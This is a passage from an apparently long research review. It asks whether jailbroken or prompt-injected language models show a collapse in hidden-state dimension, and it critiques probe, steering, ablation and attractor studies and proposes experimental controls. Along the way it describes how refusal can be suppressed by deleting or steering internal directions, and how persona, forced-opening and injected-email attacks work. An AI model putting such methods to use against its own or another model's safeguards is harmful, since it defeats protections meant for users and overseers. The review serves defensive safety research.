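Subtracting the average shift for benign questions was useful for a different purpose, finding the refusal direction. With the template matched, the leading component's cosine similarity with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds was only between 0.18 and 0.39. After the subtraction, it was between 0.50 and 0.86.

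The choice of prompts also affected the rank, even without an attack. With the template matched, the shift for harmful requests needed 12 components in Llama and 17 in Gemma, about half as many as the shift for benign factual questions, which needed about 24 and 34. Qwen showed little difference. Safety training may push harmful requests in a more uniform direction, or the harmful requests may resemble one another more than the factual questions do.

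Differences unrelated to safety can also have low rank. When Nakamura compared English with French text, or questions with statements, describing the differences in Llama and Gemma took about 31 to 37 components out of several thousand. Concepts that models represent along straight directions generally produce low ranks, so a low rank alone does not identify safety training, and we have no reason to expect it to identify an attack.

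Nakamura then tested whether the leading directions affected behaviour by deleting them from the chat models' hidden states in a band of middle layers. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that Llama and Qwen still refused. Before any deletion, Llama refused 97 percent and Qwen refused 96 percent.

| Directions deleted | Llama, leading | Llama, random | Qwen, leading |
|---|---|---|---|
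| 1 | 85 | 97 | 92 |
| 3 | 80 | 94 | 54 |
| 5 | 92 | 93 | 24 |
| 10 | 66 | 96 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 87 | 1 |
| 50 | 3 | 95 | 1 |

In Gemma, deleting only the leading direction stopped nearly all refusals. The leading directions clearly matter more than random ones, but a direction's variance is a poor guide to its effect. In Llama, deleting only the second direction left refusals at 99 percent, and deleting five directions suppressed refusal less than deleting three. An attack that removes a direction could therefore change a spectral measure a lot but hardly change behaviour, or the reverse.

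The refusal rates need some caution because Nakamura counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained one of 15 key phrases, so a garbled reply would count as not refusing. The leading directions probably carry more of the hidden state than random ones do, and deleting 20 or 50 of them may damage the model in other ways. A language model checked some of Llama's replies, but only those produced with zero, three or five directions deleted.

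A higher rank also did not by itself make safe behaviour more robust in a small test network. Nakamura trained the network on a simple classification task and required a fixed "safe" answer for one region of its inputs, then added a training penalty to spread the resulting change over more directions. Two settings of the penalty gave the same rank, about 51 of 128 possible components. After Nakamura deleted the 40 leading directions, one network still gave the safe answer every time, while the other gave it only 10 percent of the time.

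Nakamura's study covers changes made by training, not prompt jailbreaks, so the factors of 2.0 to 3.9 do not estimate the error in any attack study. But they show that formatting can change a measured rank by more than many plausible attack effects would.

### Separation in the first layer

If clean and attacked inputs are already easy to tell apart in the first layer, as they were for Fay and colleagues, the difference probably lies in the text. By the end of that layer, the last token has attended to the earlier tokens only once, before they had attended to one another. Its hidden state is therefore close to a weighted average of the separate words and their positions. It can carry information about vocabulary, format and length, but little about whether one sentence overrides another. Most of the computation that determines whether the model will obey happens in later layers.

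Wang and colleagues tested first-layer probes on three models. The probes classified 94 to 98 percent of prompts correctly when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, but detected only 23 to 33 percent of harmful prompts from a new collection. Probes on the middle layers did only slightly better, detecting 32 to 46 percent of the new harmful prompts.

Other studies suggest that early layers mostly encode surface features of the text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) finds that in Llama 3.1 8B, hidden states barely move along a learned harm direction in roughly the first eight layers, then move steadily further along it through the middle layers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) finds that an early-layer probe separated two harmless collections of text better than it separated harmful prompts from benign ones.

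*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* instead interprets early separation as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after it receives the input. The words of a prompt can be good clues to the writer's intent, so an early probe might make a useful filter. But the same words are present when the model refuses, so early separation can't be a sign of takeover.

The same reasoning applies to a loss of dimensions or loops. In Fay and colleagues' data for Llama 3 8B, the gap in loops between clean and poisoned clouds was already about as large at layer 1 as at layers 8 and 24. Differences between the passages could well account for much of that gap. In Mistral 7B, the gap was tiny at layer 1 and grew sharply by layer 8, so text differences that show up at layer 1 can't explain it as directly. But hidden states in deeper layers also vary with genre, subject and phrasing, so a late gap needs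 controls too.

### A detector that failed on harder benign prompts

The choice of benign prompts can reverse a result. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used a model's output matrix to turn the hidden state of each prompt token into next-token probabilities, then calculated their entropy. Their best score for Llama 3.1 8B was the share of token-to-token steps where the entropy fell. This share tended to be larger for harmful prompts.

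They first compared three collections of harmful prompts with two collections of benign ones. They then replaced the benign prompts with a set from JailbreakBench, whose authors had written them to resemble harmful requests. The average AUROC fell below 0.5 in all three models:

| Model | Original benign prompts | Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
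| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

A score that had lost its signal would have an AUROC near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.348 means that the score usually ranked the benign prompt as more harmful than the harmful one. For Llama, the AUROC against one of the harmful collections was 0.09, so the ranking was wrong in 91 percent of pairs. The prompts must still have differed in something that affects the score, evidently something other than harmfulness.

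Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how prompts are composed. It could also reflect prompt length, since they left comparisons with length, vocabulary and topic to future work. In the first layer they examined in Llama, the highest entropy of any token in the prompt already separated the original sets with an AUROC of 0.930. That early in the network, a token's entropy depends largely on the token itself, and a longer prompt is more likely to contain a high-entropy token.

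The new benign prompts resembled the harmful ones in subject as well as form, so the failure doesn't show which of the two matters. Some were also borderline, such as a request to write an email asking a user for login credentials. Wang and colleagues' edited prompts are cleaner evidence about form because they keep the sentence structure but remove the harmful subject.

The original scores also provide little evidence about takeover. The harmful collections consist mostly of requests without a jailbreak, and the Llama and Gemma models were base versions with no safety training to overcome. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether any of the models complied.

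### Controls for a sound comparison

No published study of dimension under attack appears to combine all the controls it would need. Five would deal with most of the problems above:

- Matched prompts: each attacked input needs a clean version with the same task, template, token position and, as far as possible, length. Kale and Vishwanath paired each injection with the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The usual probes flagged a median of 80 percent of these clean counterparts as attacks.
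- Benign text of the same form: a harmless request should go inside the jailbreak wrapper, and a harmless notice inside the formatting of an injection. The usual probes flagged 98 percent of such notices. After Kale and Vishwanath added both kinds of control to the training data, the false alarms fell to 17 percent for the clean counterparts and 11 percent for the notices, while the probes still caught 95 percent of successful attacks.
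- Failed attacks: the comparison that bears on takeover is between successful and failed attacks, balanced within each attack method to avoid the shortcut that may have affected Kirch and colleagues' probes.
- Equal samples: every cloud needs the same number of points, drawn from a similar number of templates, subjects and attack families.
- Several measures: a study should report at least a centred spectral measure, an estimate of intrinsic dimension with its neighbourhood size, and mean cosine similarity. Choosing them in advance prevents a search for whichever one falls.

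Putting benign requests in the same jailbreak wrapper as harmful ones shows how much of a drop in participation ratio to attribute to the wrapper. If the wrapper lowers the ratio from 50 to 30 for harmful requests and from 60 to 36 for benign ones, both have fallen by 40 percent, and the wrapper is enough to explain the whole drop. If the ratio for benign requests falls only from 60 to 54, most of the drop for harmful requests needs another explanation. Comparing successful and failed attacks that use the same wrapper would then show whether the rest of the drop is associated with takeover.

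That last comparison can never match the text perfectly before the reply begins. At that point, the hidden states depend only on the model and the prompt, so identical prompts produce identical states, even if random sampling of the reply makes one attack succeed and the other fail. Researchers can instead compare prompts with small differences in wording and average over many goals and wrappers. They can also measure the hidden states during the reply, but by then the model has written different words in each case, and those affect the dimension too.

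## Whether collapse causes takeover, follows from it or merely accompanies it

A well-controlled comparison could show that hidden states occupy fewer dimensions in successful attacks than in failed ones, but not that the loss of dimensions causes the attacks to succeed. To find out whether it does, researchers need to know when the loss happens and what changes when they produce or reverse it.

### The causal view and its proposed test

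The causal view is strongest as an explanation of how a model refuses the right requests. If the bookshop assistant loses track of the ending it would give away, or of the possibility that the fictional scene only disguises the request, the request may look harmless. On this view, very different attacks all succeed because they leave the model with too few considerations to weigh.

The clearest statement of this view seems to be a proposal submitted in early 2026 to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety. The author argues that a persona prompt locks the model into one identity, a slowly escalating conversation draws its attention to its own recent replies, and an appeal to authority reduces the model's evaluation to a single question. The forum's automatic filter rejected the proposal under a rule against heavily AI-assisted writing, not for its idea. No one appears to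 have published results from the proposed experiments or a better-established statement of the full claim.

The evidence that attacks narrow attention is weak. Dang and colleagues built a defence that intervenes more strongly when attention is more spread out during the reply than over the last part of the prompt. It raised the average share of jailbreaks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted from 38 to 97 percent. They warn that spread-out attention is not in itself a sign of harm, and they don't compare successful with failed attacks, but the defence's success would be surprising if attacks reliably narrowed attention.

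The author's examples also don't show whether takeover depends on how many considerations the model loses or only on which ones. Work on refusal directions already covers attacks that remove one critical consideration, so a causal claim about dimension must be that a model becomes easier to take over when it loses enough directions, even if none of them is a refusal direction.

The shape of a cloud made from many prompts can't directly affect what the model does, because each run uses only its own hidden states. A low-dimensional cloud could matter only through what it implies about each run. For example, if every attacked prompt has the same value along some direction, later layers can't use that direction to tell one request from another. The shape of a cloud made from one prompt's token states could affect the run directly, because attention can draw on all those states at once.

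To test the idea, the author planned to jailbreak several models, insert an unrelated prompt into each conversation, and then repeat the harmful request. Some of these prompts were meant to expand what the model represents, such as requests for five cultural perspectives on a topic or an explanation of octopus intelligence. The controls were plain interruptions, such as arithmetic and simple factual questions. The author gave a 40 percent chance that the expanding prompts would restore refusals significantly more than the controls, and a 25 percent chance that the controls would work just as well.

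The design usefully includes plain interruptions, but the experiment could not detect a change in dimension, because the online service the author planned to use returns the models' replies and not their hidden states. Unrelated text can change how often a jailbreak succeeds for reasons other than a change in dimension. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports that adding a personality description to the system prompt raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2 7B from 2 to 58 percent. With a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B, another description cut the success rate from 54 to 2 percent.

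The same study also tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, in a setting where the attack normally worked 14 percent of the time. Asking the model to act as a philosophy tutor, which encourages open-ended ethical discussion, raised the attack's success rate by 50 percentage points, while asking it to act as a performance engineer lowered the rate by 10 points. The broader role made the model easier to attack, the opposite of what the proposal would suggest. However, the study did not measure the dimension of the hidden states, and it assigned the roles before the attack instead of using them to interrupt it.

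Varied text may also disrupt a model more than repetitive text for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted other text partway through. When the model kept its full history, 74 to 79 percent of runs ended outside their original group of outputs after long insertions of varied text, compared with 54 to 58 percent after repeated text. If expanding prompts work better than arithmetic ones, their variety or length could be the reason.

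Kaplanski also found that, in the main setting, two runs with nothing inserted ended in different groups about 35 percent of the time. The proposed test would therefore need uninterrupted conversations in which the experimenter repeats the request, to measure how often a jailbreak fails by chance on a second attempt.

With an open-weight model, researchers could measure dimension as well as behaviour, but they would have to specify in advance which cloud should expand. Inserting the same question about octopuses into every conversation might raise the dimension of the token states within each one. But the conversations would also have more text in common, which could lower the dimension of the last-token cloud.

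### Predictions about timing, failed attacks and interventions

The three readings differ in what they predict:

| Test | Collapse causes takeover | Takeover causes collapse | Collapse is an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the outcome is settled | After the outcome is settled | Often from the first layer |
| Failed attacks with matched text | Little or no collapse | Little or no collapse | The same collapse |
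| Remove dimensions but keep the refusal signal | More compliance | No change | No change |
| Restore the refusal signal but not the dimensions | Attack still succeeds | Refusal returns, and dimensions recover later | Refusal returns, but the collapse remains |

Failed attacks can show that collapse is an artifact, but not whether it is a cause or a symptom of takeover, because in either case there should be less collapse when an attack fails. If collapse is a cause, greater collapse should also make an attack more likely to succeed. The one relevant series of measurements doesn't fit this, since the scatter ratio in Parekh's backdoored model was lowest when the attack succeeded least often.

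To use timing as evidence, researchers have to find when the outcome is settled. One way is to copy hidden states from a refused run into a jailbroken run and see where this restores refusal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) compares copying states around the onset, the token where refusal begins to form, with copying them around the final token. When the researchers copied states at only one or three tokens, copying around the onset generally worked better. In Llama 3.2 3B, it restored refusal more than 60 percent of the time at best, against about 30 percent for the final token. A study that measures dimension only at the final token could therefore miss an earlier loss of dimension, or mistake a late effect for a cause.

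The outcome can also be reversed after the reply has begun. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines an attack that forces the reply to open with an agreeable phrase. The researchers calculated the average difference between the hidden states of refused and attacked replies, then added this vector back during the attack. Adding it at the first token restored refusal in 13 percent of cases, over the first half of the reply in 74 percent, and throughout the reply in 78 percent. A loss of dimensions early in the reply could therefore come before the outcome is settled. No published study appears to have tracked dimension alongside this kind of intervention.

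The third test in the table is possible in principle. Suppose the hidden states vary equally in 101 directions, one of which carries the refusal signal. Replacing the coordinates along 50 of the others with their averages lowers the participation ratio from 101 to 51, while each state keeps its position along the refusal direction. If the loss of dimensions causes takeover, the model should then comply more often. Researchers would also have to check its answers to ordinary questions, because deleting half the variance could damage the model in ways unrelated to safety.

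Experimenters should hold the refusal signal fixed only at the layer they edit. Losing dimensions might cause takeover by weakening the refusal signal in later layers, and fixing the signal at every layer would block that effect. If the signal stays strong in the later layers and the model still refuses, that is evidence against the view that collapse causes takeover.

### Restoring refusal without restoring dimensions

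Researchers have come closer to running the last test in the table. Adding the same vector to every hidden state shifts them all but leaves their participation ratio, effective rank and intrinsic dimension unchanged. If this makes the model refuse where it had complied, the model did not need more dimensions at that layer to refuse.

The refusal vector in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* restored refusals for most harmful requests. A random vector of the same length restored none. The refusal vector raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12 to 18 percent, so it didn't just make the model refuse everything. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a factual question it would otherwise get wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a refusal direction turned up to 87 percent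 of wrong answers into refusals.

These results are evidence against the claim that low dimension alone keeps a model under an attacker's control, but they don't rule out a weaker causal role. The dimension might rise in later layers after the edit, and an earlier loss of dimensions might have helped remove the refusal signal.

Nakamura's experiment deleting directions from Llama's hidden states also gives little support to the view that collapse causes takeover, because deleting 20 leading directions affected refusal far more than deleting 50 random ones. However, 50 random directions out of 4,096 carry only about 1 percent of the variance on average.

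*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* tests the opposite edit, removing what an attack adds. The researchers switched off the three features that had strengthened most in each of four successful attacks, but the models still didn't refuse. They suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features. Four attacks is a very small sample, but the result doesn't suggest that a jailbreak fixes the model on one or two features.

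### A defence that reduces dimensions

*The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* seems to contradict most directly the view that collapse causes takeover, because its models became harder to jailbreak when the researchers restricted their dimensions with two methods. The first projects the queries and keys of a single attention head onto fewer dimensions, for example from 128 to 64 in Llama-2 7B. Queries and keys are the vectors that determine which tokens the head attends to. The second method adds a bottleneck after the first layer to compress each hidden state and expand it again.

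Both methods further train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so the researchers also trained models without the projections. They then attacked all the models by steering, or editing the hidden states directly instead of changing the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused under one such attack.

| Defence | Llama-2 7B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Qwen2 7B |
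|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 41 | 11 |
| Training used for the head projection | 66 | 37 | 14 |
| The same training with the projection | 94 | 90 | 89 |
| Training used for the bottleneck | 55 | 0 | 8 |
| The same training with the bottleneck | 95 | 82 | 23 |

The projections clearly added to the effect of the training, though the bottleneck did little for Qwen. But without any attack, the head projection raised refusals of harmless requests from 0 to 28 percent in Llama and from 0 to 25 percent in Gemma. It also lowered scores on a mathematics test from 24 to 2 percent in Llama, from 51 to 15 in Gemma and from 82 to 28 in Qwen. The bottleneck largely preserved mathematics scores in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it lowered them about as much as the head projection did.

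These results only partly fit the causal view. With fewer dimensions available, some models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But they mostly erred by refusing too much, while the causal view predicts that they should comply. The pattern was clearer when the researchers projected eight heads in Llama instead of one. Under attack, the model refused 88 to 99 percent of harmful requests, depending on which heads they chose, and also 83 to 99 percent of harmless ones. Refusing everything requires little ability to tell requests apart, so a model may be able to do it with very few dimensions.

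However, the experiments may not have lowered the dimension of the hidden states. The head projection affects where one head attends, but the hidden states keep all their coordinates. The main bottleneck experiment on Llama limits the hidden states to 2,048 dimensions at one point in the network, far more than the few tens they typically occupy, and later layers can add variation in any direction. The paper's list of training settings gives 64 instead, a much tighter limit. The researchers report no participation ratio, effective rank or intrinsic dimension for the resulting states.

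They also didn't test ordinary jailbreak prompts. A steering attack needs a direction that controls refusal, and the projections seem to work by making that direction harder to find. In plots of the two main components, harmful and harmless requests no longer formed clearly separate groups. The projections might not protect against a persona prompt, because the attacker doesn't need to find a direction to use one.

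The paper's theoretical argument is also too weak to explain the result. It uses an upper limit on how flexibly a linear classifier can fit N examples in D dimensions. This limit grows as √(D/N), so halving D lowers it by only 29 percent. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can still separate almost any set of up to 2,049 points, whatever their labels, and Arditi and colleagues needed only 256 instructions to calculate a refusal direction. The defence is therefore evidence that restricting a model's dimensions doesn't necessarily make it comply, but it doesn't show that a collapse of hidden states would protect it.

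### Rank and fragility in merged models

If concentrating safety in few dimensions made a model fragile, models whose safety training had a lower rank should be easier to jailbreak. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for this relation in *When Skills Meet Safety*, a study of merged models, which developers make by adding a specialist model's weight changes to a safety-trained model. On plain harmful requests, mathematics merges based on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B looked similarly safe. But a set of jailbreak templates succeeded against the Qwen merges 66 to 76 percent of the time, compared with 22 to 24 percent for the Llama merges.

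Ma and colleagues estimated the safety update in five models by taking each original model's weights and subtracting those of a public copy whose refusal direction had been removed. The participation ratio of this difference was 1.014 and 1.020 in the two fragile models, 1.013 and 1.017 in the two robust ones, and 1.018 in a model that was already unsafe without an attack. An entropy-based effective rank was between 1.09 and 1.14, and neither measure varied consistently with fragility.

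But the method almost guarantees values near 1, because removing a single direction r from a weight matrix W changes W by rrᵀW, which has rank one whatever W is. The measurements therefore mostly reflect how someone removed refusal from the copies, and they would look much the same if the original safety training had changed many directions. They also measure changes in weights, and a low-rank change in the weights can alter hidden states in ways that depend on the prompt. The result therefore provides almost no evidence for or against a collapse during an attack.

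### Jailbroken states as attractors

In neuroscience, an attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, borrowed this idea to propose that a language model has semi-stable safe and jailbroken states, and that a strong enough disturbance moves it from one to the other. Takeover could then look like collapse, because many different attacks would end in the same region of hidden states.

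Chia and Pan trained a classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 9. It distinguished successful from failed attacks with 69 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a classifier given only a separate model's summary of the prompt. They then computed the average difference between the hidden states of the two groups and added this vector to the hidden states of failed attacks. After two rounds, they kept 99 prompts that had produced a jailbreak both times. In further runs, the vector had a statistically significant effect on nine of these prompts, while a shuffled version had no significant effect on those nine.

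The effect is modest even among prompts chosen because the vector seemed to work. With 99 tests at the 5 percent level, up to about five could appear significant by chance. Testing the shuffled vector only on the nine successes also favours the original vector, since some of those successes may have been due to chance.

Chia and Pan found that the change persisted through later layers, which they took as a sign of attractor dynamics. But an attractor also has to pull states back after a small push, and they didn't test that. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports a more demanding test, on false answers instead of attacks. A correct and a false answer to the same prompt began from the same hidden state and separated at the first sampled token. A change at a single step turned correct runs into false ones 87.5 percent of the time, while false runs usually stayed false after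 a single-step correction.

The forced-opening attack gave a similar result. Correcting one token restored few refusals, while correcting half the reply restored most. An attractor would explain this, but so would the continued influence of the agreeable words left in the reply.

Even if jailbroken states settle into one region, they need not lose dimensions. Suppose the states vary in 100 directions, with a variance of 4 in each. If they all move halfway towards their mean, every variance falls to 1 and the participation ratio is still 100. If the variance falls to 1 in only 90 directions, the ratio falls to about 68. If the other ten variances then fall to 1 as well, the ratio rises back to 100. Convergence reduces the states' spread, but its effect on their dimension depends on how evenly the variances shrink. It guarantees a dimension of zero only if all the states reach a single point.

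Ordinary text may produce attractors too. The 2026 paper *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* proposes that differently worded prompts about the same subject, such as the Python programming language, lead to nearby hidden states.

If the conjecture in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* is right, a set of jailbreaks on one subject would converge whether or not they succeeded. Hidden states can also spread out as they settle into attractors. In *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden states of 400 continuations of a single prompt started close together and spread out into several clusters, typically four.

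Models that process images as well as text provide some evidence for a distinct jailbroken region. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports that their jailbroken states lay apart from their states for both refusals and answers to benign requests. However, the jailbroken replies often included warnings about risk or illegality. A model that warns about harm while complying evidently still detects it, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the attack displaced information about harm.

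### Commitment as a common cause

A loss of dimensions could also accompany takeover because both follow from something else. When a model's response is narrowed to one kind, its hidden states may stop representing alternatives that no longer matter. A successful attack that led to a narrow response would then lower the dimension, but so would a refusal or an ordinary instruction that narrowed the response.

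The multiple-choice experiments by Joshi and colleagues fit this explanation, because intrinsic dimension typically fell once the models became decisive, even though nobody was attacking them. Refusals may narrow the hidden states even more, because many refusals open with similar words whatever the request. In Fay and colleagues' data for Llama 3 8B, refused injections were the ones that looked collapsed in the middle layers.

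If commitment is the common cause, dimension should depend on how varied the replies are and not on who controls the model. Harmless injections could test this. One set of emails could tell the assistant to reply with a fixed sentence about cheese, and another could tell it to write a poem about the subject of each email. In other conversations, the user would give the same two instructions directly. On the commitment explanation, dimension should be low for the fixed sentence and higher for the poems, whether the instruction came from the attacker or the user. If takeover has an effect of its own, the injected instructions should produce a lower dimension than the user's, even when the replies are equally varied.
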